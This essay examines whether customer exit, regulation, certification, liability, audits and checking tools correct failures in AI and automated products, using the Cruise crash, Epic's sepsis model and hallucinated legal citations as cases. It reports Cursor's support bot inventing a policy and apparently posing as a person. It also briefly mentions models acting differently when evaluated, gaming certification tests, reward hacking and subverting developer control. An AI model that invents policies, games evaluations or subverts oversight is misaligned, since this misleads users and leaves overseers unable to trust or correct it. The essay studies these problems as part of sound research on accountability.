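In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the person still underneath, and travelled another 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, according to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*. Cruise met state officials on 3 October but did not disclose the second movement, according to the suspension order from California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department learned of it from another government agency, and only then got the rest of the video.

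On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within days, Cruise grounded its whole fleet to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the considerable time and resources the business would need (GM, 2024).

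Passengers had no obvious part in any of this. The injured person was a pedestrian, and Californians couldn't take a driverless Cruise taxi once the permits were gone, so this case doesn't show whether passengers would have left. Much of the complaining had come from San Francisco's city government. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the city's earlier request that another regulator require safety standards before letting driverless cars expand there.

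Public opinion probably mattered too, since Cruise grounded cars that California's order didn't cover. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe regulation's role in self-driving as "small but helpful", which seems too modest here. They also say that Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence.

The case also shows how much can stay hidden even when it's clear whose product was involved. Everyone knew whose car had hit the pedestrian, but the regulator didn't know what the car did next, and the company didn't volunteer the video it had.

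### Cursor's customers found the fault themselves

Customers left Cursor, the AI code editor, in April 2025, though nobody outside the company knows how many. Cursor was logging some programmers out when they switched between computers. They emailed customer support, and "Sam" replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) explains that Sam was an AI system that had made up the policy. One user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, the news spread quickly among programmers, and people began to report that they were cancelling.

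The company reacted within days. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised publicly and wrote that customers could use Cursor on several machines. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports that Cursor also refunded the developer who reported the problem, fixed the bug behind the logouts and started labelling AI-written support emails.

To some extent, this was market discipline working well. But the email stating the invented policy was plausible and addressed a real problem, so a customer who read it alone had little reason to doubt it. Some of those who cancelled may have believed it and left because they disliked the policy, while others may have left because a machine had posed as a person. Cursor would have lost the first group because of an error they hadn't noticed. If the AI had invented a policy that customers liked, such as a generous refund,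 they would have found out it was false only when they tried to claim the refund.

Goldman also quotes a customer who left over a visible failure. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare AI company, kept getting an error message from Cursor's coding agent with instructions to try again in a few minutes. She complained, which Hirschman calls voice, and got the same canned reply several times. She then stopped using the product, which he calls exit.

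Neither episode seems to have done Cursor lasting damage. It had reached $100 million in annual revenue by the time of the false policy, and in 2026 it was still releasing new versions of its coding agent. The repair was also easy. Cursor labelled its AI's emails, which warns customers to be careful but doesn't make the emails more accurate.

### A sepsis alarm that hundreds of hospitals adopted

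In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs, and doctors need to treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019:

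| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Patient developed sepsis and the model missed it | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Model raised an alert | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Model caught sepsis in a patient who had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

When Epic's model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of giving a higher score to a random patient who developed sepsis than to a random patient who didn't. Guessing would have a 50% chance. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its information sheet, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

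Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset of each to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting that a doctor is already worried. Narayanan and Kapoor note that one of the inputs to Epic's model was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics.

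A later Michigan study tested this more directly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model's accuracy fell to 62% when it used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* points out that staff usually suspect sepsis by the time they order tests, so a prediction is unlikely to help them much then.

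A doctor would find this kind of failure hard to notice. The model raises its score when the doctor already suspects sepsis, so it seems accurate. When it misses a patient, no alert appears, and the doctor may never think about that. False alarms are much easier to notice, since about seven in eight alerts were false.

Staff did notice some of this. Employees at several large health systems told the news site STAT that the tool routinely missed sepsis and raised too many false alarms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* later reported that doctors had learned to ignore the alerts and some hospitals had turned them off.

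Turning off the alerts is a form of exit, but it put little financial pressure on Epic, which doesn't charge for the model. A hospital would have had to replace its whole records system to put serious financial pressure on the company. STAT also found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its algorithms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model.

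Epic disputed the Michigan results, arguing that the researchers had set the alert threshold too low for ordinary doctors and nurses and hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This is a reasonable objection to the number of false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce them, although the model would then miss even more cases. But the objection doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients whom the model might have helped. That is a real benefit, but about 38 patients had alerts for each one who might have been helped. Epic also cited hospitals that had reported fewer sepsis deaths after adopting the model, including Prisma Health, which reported a 22% reduction.

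Epic released a better model in August 2022 and switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) quotes Epic as saying that development began in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out. So the paper didn't start the work, though it may have influenced it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. This is a substantial improvement, though the new version still produces many false alarms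 and the study didn't test whether it saves lives.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one. In 2021 Epic counted 170 customers for the original, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If those counts are comparable, most of the original customers kept a model that outside researchers had publicly criticised, three years after Epic released a better one. The delay may have practical causes, such as the work of adjusting the new model to local patients, which all four health systems in the 2026 study did before using it.

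Hospitals can't simply rely on each other's experience either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the old model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so it was worse than guessing in one place and quite good in another. More hospitals may now be checking for themselves. In a 2024 government survey, ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI said they had tested at least some of their models for accuracy. But 80% used models from the company that supplied their records system, which are the hardest to leave.

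### Invented court cases

Lawyers can check a chatbot's answers more easily than doctors can, because they can look up any court decision it cites and see whether it exists. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the story made headlines around the world.

Lawyers have kept submitting AI hallucinations to courts. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 979 court cases involving AI hallucinations in his public database by 1 March 2026. Opposing lawyers and judges are well placed to find these errors, because an opponent gains by showing that a citation is false and a judge has to read the cases before relying on them.

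It is much harder to tell whether exposure has made the errors rarer, because the database counts the cases that somebody caught, not the filings that lawyers prepared with AI. Suppose lawyers used AI for 100,000 filings in one year and 500,000 a few years later, while the share in which a court caught an invented case fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. The yearly count would rise from 200 to 500 even though that share had halved. Haber argues that hallucinations become more frequent as models improve, but supports this with a newspaper report from May 2025, which is thin evidence about the models lawyers use now.

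The count shows that publicity didn't end the practice. Because it includes only people who got caught, it can't show whether some lawyers gave up AI, started checking its citations or moved to a better product.

Courts also put most of the pressure on the lawyer. A judge who finds an invented case in a brief can fine the lawyer who signed it, and the AI company usually isn't a party to the proceedings. This is fair enough, since the lawyer vouched for the brief to the court. But the fine affects the company only if the lawyer then leaves or complains. A lawyer who feels foolish for not checking may well keep the subscription and check next time.

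Invented citations last longer where nobody has a reason to attack the work. Haber mentions a scientific article that the journal PLOS ONE retracted after finding 18 references it couldn't verify. Peer reviewers had let them through. Courts probably also catch invented cases more often than subtler errors. If a chatbot cites a real decision but misstates what the court decided, an opponent has to read the decision to notice the error.

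### The cases side by side

| | Cruise | Cursor's support emails | Epic's sepsis model | Invented court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the product? | Taxi passengers | Programmers | Hospital staff | Lawyers |
| Who bore the harm? | A pedestrian | The same programmers | Patients, and staff who had to deal with false alarms | Clients, opponents and courts, and lawyers who were fined |
| Who found the fault? | A government agency, which told the regulator | Users, and then the company | Staff noticed problems, and outside researchers measured them | Opposing lawyers and judges |
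| How long did it take? | About three weeks until the suspension | Days | About three years from release to the Michigan study | Varies, and some may never come to light |
| Did customers leave? | They had no chance to in California | Some reportedly cancelled | Some hospitals turned off the alerts, but many kept the old model | Unknown |
| What changed? | Cruise grounded its fleet, and GM later ended funding | Cursor fixed the bug and labelled AI emails | Epic released a better model in 2022 | Courts punished lawyers, but the errors continued |

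Cursor made the fastest repair. The people who paid for its product also suffered from the fault and could compare experiences online. Claude's users were in a similar position when its quality fell in 2025. In the other cases, much of the harm fell on people who hadn't chosen the product, and someone with a professional duty or an interest in finding errors had to look for them.

These are four well-known cases, so they can't show how often each pattern occurs. They leave out faults that nobody found and faults that a company fixed quietly after a few customers left.

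### Customers switch, but mostly to something new

Usage data cover far more customers than these cases do. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed 249 AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can reach models from many companies through one connection. Switching models there is about as easy as it can be. The data run from January to April 2025, so the models are old, but the developers' behaviour is still informative.

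Developers adopted improved models quickly, and demand settled within a few weeks of a release. But they didn't always switch from a competitor's model. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival models didn't obviously change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of the comparable models lost much business, and Fradkin concludes that the new model expanded the market.

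Claude 3.7 Sonnet also remained more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost less and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and scored 60.4%, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had strengths the benchmark didn't measure, customers may have been loyal to the brand, or coding tools may have worked better with Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also new, and its free version limited how much developers could use it.

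So measured performance was a poor guide to market share in this example, but users may still have considered reliability. Programmers who preferred Claude may have learned from experience that it made fewer of the mistakes they cared about, or they may have been used to it. The usage figures fit both explanations, and benchmark scores don't measure silent failures.

The same apps often used several models at once. In principle this helps market discipline, because a developer with access to two models can compare their answers and move work between them without cancelling anything. But Fradkin saw totals for each app, not for each person. An app may use one model for hard tasks and a cheaper one for easy tasks, and its users may never see two answers to the same question. The data also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly, who are much more typical of the public than programmers and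 people chatting with fictional characters.

Large businesses seem to behave similarly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It concludes that businesses rarely replace one provider with another and tend to add a second.

This makes changes in market share easy to misread. The same paper reports that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. That shift could have happened without many customers leaving OpenAI. If a business spends $100 with one provider and the next year adds $100 with another, the first provider's share falls from 100% to 50%, even though it still receives $100.

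If 11% of teams change provider in a year, about 1% change in an average month, for any reason. In the subscription example, the low-quality product lost 4% of its customers a month over failures alone when users noticed 80% of the failures, and 0.5% when they noticed 10%. Real business customers therefore seem either slower to leave than the example's customers who noticed 80% of failures, or more satisfied with what they buy.

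Market discipline can be strong even when few customers switch. In Hörner's model, the threat of losing customers makes firms work harder, so customers may seldom need to leave. Customers can also get away from an error without leaving, by upgrading to a better version from the same company. But the company can't tell from upgrades alone whether customers wanted fewer errors, faster answers or a new feature.

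Customers who explain why they are leaving often cite a problem they couldn't miss. In *Cancellation of Google AI Pro Subscription*, a thread on Google's own forum, people threatened to move to Claude, Codex or Cursor because usage limits had locked them out of Google's coding tool for days. The thread is only an anecdote, and angry customers are the ones who post. Still, everyone who hits a usage limit notices it and knows which company to blame. A company competing for these customers has good reason to raise its limits, but may get less credit for fixing a bug they haven't noticed.

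To separate these reasons, a company would have to compare customers who received more errors with otherwise similar customers who received fewer, at the same price and on the same version. OpenAI came close when it compared how long users kept using Codex on different hardware. A company could go further by having experts check a random sample of answers, then tracking whether the customers who received wrong ones cancelled more often than the rest. If they didn't, the errors were probably not driving customers away.

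## What can stand in for the user's judgement?

Outside researchers measured the faults in Epic's sepsis model, and judges and opposing lawyers caught the invented court cases. There are several ways to arrange this kind of scrutiny in advance, and they help at different stages between a failure and its correction. Certificates help buyers find a better product before anything goes wrong. Liability makes a company pay for harm even if the victim remains a customer. Auditors can look for failures that haven't happened yet, and checking tools help users notice errors themselves.

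### Why an honest seller wants proof

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products off the market. A lemon is a bad used car. Its owner knows it is bad but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and owners of good cars may not sell because that price is too low.

Suppose a careful AI product is worth $20 a month to a user and costs $14 to supply, while a careless one is worth $6 and costs $4. If half of the products are careful and users can't tell which, they will pay at most $13, the average value. That doesn't cover the cost of supplying a careful product, so the careful companies withdraw. Users then realise that only careless products are left and pay no more than $6. The careful companies could have stayed if at least 57% of products had been careful, because the average value would then have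 reached $14.

A careful company would therefore like to prove its quality. If buyers believed the proof, it could charge up to $20, so a certificate would be worth having if it cost less than $6 a month per customer. Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and professional licences as ways real markets deal with the problem.

The AI market hasn't collapsed, and companies charge more for their best models. Users can judge part of what they buy, such as how well a model writes or how fast it answers, so a company can charge extra for better prose. Akerlof's argument applies to the qualities they can't judge, so a company may struggle to charge extra for a model that notices exceptions in the later clauses of a contract.

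Sellers often disclose selectively or bury bad news in complicated documents, as *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) explains. An AI company, for example, can publish the benchmarks on which its model does well and leave out the others. In theory, companies would publish their quality without being forced to if proof were free. The best company would do so to stand out, the second best would follow to avoid looking average, and so on until buyers took silence as a sign of poor quality.

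### Grades and labels

Restaurant hygiene is a good test of compulsory disclosure, because diners can't see the kitchen. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the grade of A, B or C from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

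The evidence that the grades reduced illness is weak. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the fall in illness in 2019 with more data and found similar falls in other southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the number of cases in the region before the grades came in. The grades may well have changed what restaurants and diners did, though.

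Erlei and colleagues tested labels for AI. They gave 330 people 30 decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review was fake or whether a skin blemish was cancerous. For each decision, people could answer it themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

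Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label. The label was high for all good systems and for a third of the lemons, which resemble products that do well on a benchmark but badly in real use. The first two columns of percentages below follow from this design, and the last column converts participants' extra earnings into correct answers.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a randomly chosen system is right | Chance if people choose only high labels | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
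|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The labels had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. In the market with nine lemons, the labels helped little because three of the four systems with high labels were lemons. People would have done better there without the AI, since Erlei and colleagues expected them to get about 55% right alone.

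In the nine-lemon market, another group also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed which system was good. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. They still used AI for just 58% of decisions, although they could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time.

Participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right, so the experiment didn't involve silent failures. Even so, people without labels hardly improved at estimating how many systems were lemons. Users who don't get this feedback would presumably learn even less, so they need labels more. But real products don't usually differ as much as these systems, whose accuracy went as low as 15% on two-choice questions, where guessing would get about 50%.

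A label also only works if enough buyers understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models two companies that can each sell a low-quality or a high-quality AI. The better AI makes fewer errors but is slower and more expensive to run. Its maker can buy an accurate quality certificate, but only some users understand it. Both companies can then end up in a "quality trap", selling the low-quality AI even though society would be better off if one sold the better AI.

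Suppose certification costs a company $3 million a year, and each customer who understands the certificate adds $10 a year to profit, after subtracting the cost of the better model. A company with a million customers breaks even if 300,000 of them understand it. If only 200,000 do, the company loses $1 million a year and probably won't get certified. A standard format that doubled the number who understood would turn that loss into a gain of $1 million.

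The paper argues that certificates, minimum standards and liability are not interchangeable. Standardised certificates increase the share of users who can reward quality. Minimum standards raise quality directly, but they apply even to people who would prefer a cheaper product. Liability makes low quality more expensive for the company. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure how many real users understand an AI certificate.

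### When the certificate is wrong

The model assumes that the certifier is honest. That is harder to ensure when the seller pays the certifier, as banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A strict agency could lose a bank's business to a more lenient one.

In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to make pollution audits more honest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some readings checked again. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The results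 suggest that how auditors get their work matters a great deal, even when they are private firms that could have done honest audits all along.

A seller may also know how to beat an honest certifier's test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Public report cards on hospitals gave providers a reason to avoid the sickest patients, a problem Erlei and colleagues mention. An AI company could train its model on questions like those in a certification test without improving it elsewhere. The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI showing how models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

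AI certificates would go out of date quickly too. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning in March 2026, so a certificate issued in February would have described a product that most customers no longer used. A certifier could deal with this by running frequent, unannounced tests on the service that customers receive. This would also make it harder for the company to prepare a special version for the test.

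### Making the company pay for harm

A certificate works only if customers act on it, but legal liability doesn't depend on customers leaving, or even on the victim being a customer. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi can sue its operator, and a patient can sue over an error that looked acceptable at the time. In the laboratory markets with four sellers and four buyers, liability worked far better than reputation, but the experimenters enforced it automatically.

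To win compensation, victims have to discover the harm, trace it to the product and prove their case. Suppose an error does $10,000 of damage, but only one victim in ten manages all this. The company then pays an average of $1,000 per error, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to $1,000 on preventing one. To raise that to the full $10,000, courts would have to award ten times the damage in the cases that succeed. Liability, like the threat of users leaving, is therefore weaker when errors are hard to notice, although victims have years to notice the harm, and one successful case can reveal a fault that affects many others.

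*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes how existing American law might apply to AI. Under negligence law, a victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Product liability instead holds a commercial seller responsible for injuries from a defective product, even if the seller was careful. Who pays may therefore depend on whether a court treats an AI system as a product or a service. Users can also be liable if they know a system's limits and rely on it in a dangerous way. Courts have used their own rules, for example, to fine lawyers who relied on invented cases.

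Insurance can turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular expense for an AI company. An insurer will charge a careless company more if it expects that company to face more claims, and it may offer discounts to companies that meet safety standards. Unlike most customers, the insurer can afford to hire people to test the product, and it loses money if they do the job badly. Weil and colleagues want insurance to be compulsory for some uses of AI, which would also help people harmed by companies too small to pay damages.

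But an insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim, so it has no financial reason to look for errors that no victim discovers. Insurers may also struggle with faults in widely used models. They can predict next year's total of car crashes fairly well because crashes mostly happen independently, but one faulty model could produce claims from many businesses at once. For the largest risks, which no insurer could cover, Weil and colleagues propose bigger punitive damages.

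The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product. The maker can also be liable for defects that its own updates introduce. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The directive makes proof easier, though victims still have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

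These rules help with attribution, which fails when a patient blames the disease instead of the search result. They don't help a patient who never suspects the AI and so never goes to court. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, but victims whose injuries take a long time to appear can have up to 25 years.

The directive also leaves out most of the losses that everyday AI errors cause. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim at all. A tenant who loses a deposit because of a chatbot's bad legal advice can't claim compensation under it, and neither can a small business that signs a bad contract after reading a faulty summary. They would have to rely on national law, such as a claim for breach of contract.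 The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

The directive does not count information as a product, so even false medical advice may fall outside it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian newspaper reader who had a toxic reaction after following a health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said minutes, but the court ruled that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose AI gives a wrong range for a liver test could try the same defence. A patient could answer that the software itself was defective because it generated the wrong range, and courts will have to decide which view is right.

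### What the outside examiners examine

An auditor can look for a failure before it harms anyone, which neither departing customers nor lawsuits can do. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The law defines frontier models by the very large amount of computing used to train them.

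The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether it has published the required facts about each new model. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

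A model's wrong liver-test ranges would not qualify, even if they delayed treatment for 10,000 people, because each patient would be harmed separately and the model would have done none of those three things. Companies must publish facts such as a model's languages and intended uses, but not its error rate. A company could therefore pass the audit with a product that often gives wrong answers.

The law partly protects auditors' independence. The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Illinois didn't adopt the random assignment and central payment that helped in Gujarat.

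Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity from a bad audit may matter more than the fine.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also invited outside assessors to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

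Access can reveal a lot to an outside assessor, but little of it may reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, as diners trust a grade in a restaurant window.

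OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the task properly). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. It controls what its report says, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally,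 though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined.

Transluce writes that the pilot's access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

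None of the published plans includes measuring how often the products give wrong answers to ordinary questions. That is a reasonable choice for a few small teams, because a model that subverts its developers could do far more harm than a bad contract summary, and customers are even less likely to notice the subversion. Some of the work may still help with everyday reliability. Better tests for reward hacking, for example, could help ordinary programmers, because a coding agent that has learned to pass tests without solving the problem writes programs that look finished but aren't.

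An audit of everyday reliability would be fairly simple to design. Experts would check a random sample of real answers and publish the error rate for each kind of task. If about 2% of answers were wrong, a sample of 3,000 would be enough to estimate the rate to within half a percentage point. Checking them at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours of expert work, which a large AI company could easily afford. The harder problems are protecting users' privacy and deciding what counts as an error when the experts disagree.

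### Tools that make errors visible

People can learn from audits how often a product fails, but to find out whether a particular answer is wrong, they have to check it. A good tool can make this much faster. In the earlier example, where a check took five minutes and the AI was wrong 1% of the time, checking was worthwhile only if an error would waste at least 14 hours or so. If a tool cut the check to ten seconds and caught just as many errors, that figure would fall to about half an hour.

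Source links are a simple example. If a summary links each sentence to a passage in the original document, a careful reader can check its accuracy one sentence at a time. A layperson may be able to tell when a passage doesn't support the sentence. But the links lead only to what the summary mentions, so a reader who follows every link can still miss an important clause that the AI left out.

A second AI model can check far more answers than a person. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a second model flags 70% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. The user then has 73 flagged answers to look at, of which 35, nearly half, are wrong. This should also make the user more alert, since people find errors more easily when errors are common. The second model misses the other 15 errors. If the two models share many blind spots and the second flags only 40% of the errors, it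 misses 30, and the user may trust those answers more because a checker has approved them.

For some work, a computer can do the checking with almost no risk of error. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in so much detail that a simple program, called a proof checker, can verify every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits AI unusually well. It doesn't matter if the AI makes up nonsense on the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The buyer only has to trust the checker, a small program that people have verified very carefully.

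Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) gives an extreme example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. In 2026 Claude spent 11 days writing a version for the proof checker Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody could sensibly read all of it, but a mathematician who trusts Lean only needs to read the few lines that state the theorem and confirm that they match Fermat's.

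The same method now works for some commercial software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Programmers had previously tested these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input up to a stated limit, including those that fuzzing doesn't try.

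EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover only 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes, running in a mathematical model of one type of computer. They establish that each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This is very useful for security, since attackers often exploit memory errors, but a program can meet all these conditions and still calculate the wrong answer.

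The faulty billing program in *Looks Fine to Me* ran without crashing but ignored refunds. A proof would have caught the error only if someone had stated that a member's balance equals charges minus refunds. A programmer who thought to write that down would probably have thought to test it too. If the AI writes the statement instead, the user has to judge whether it is the right one. That is still much easier than judging the whole program if the statement is short and the user understands the task.

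| Task | Tool | What it can catch | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Automatic tests | Errors in the cases tested | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Critical software or mathematics | Proof checker | Any breach of the stated property | Whether the property is the right one |
| Summarising a document | Links to the source | Invented or distorted claims | Whether something important is missing |
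| Finding court decisions | Legal database | Invented decisions | Whether a real decision supports the argument |
| Medical or legal advice | Second AI model | Some slips and contradictions | Whether the advice is right for this person |

The tools help least with advice. No one can write a complete formal definition of good advice for a tenant facing eviction, because good advice depends on how a particular judge may see the facts and how much risk the tenant will accept. A tool can confirm that the chatbot quoted the housing law correctly, but the tenant still needs someone with legal training to say whether the chatbot should have relied on a different law.

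When the tools work, they could strengthen market discipline considerably. In the subscription example, a tool that raised the share of failures users notice from 10% to 50% would more than quadruple what the company is willing to spend on quality. But a company that adds a tool to expose its own errors may look worse than a rival whose errors stay hidden, so it has much more reason to run the tool privately and correct the errors before users see them. Customers who want a fair comparison need a tool that works on every company's answers, and they are more likely to get it from someone who isn't selling one of the products.

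## What does a record without complaints prove about an AI system?

An AI company that wants people to trust its product can point to its record, such as millions of uses without a report of serious harm. How much this proves depends on who was looking for failures and what they could see.

### Learning from release

OpenAI makes the best-known case for learning about safety from real use. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. The company initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about malicious uses. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company expected at the time that AI would jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, and believed it could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. It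 now expects steadier progress and argues that, in that case, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

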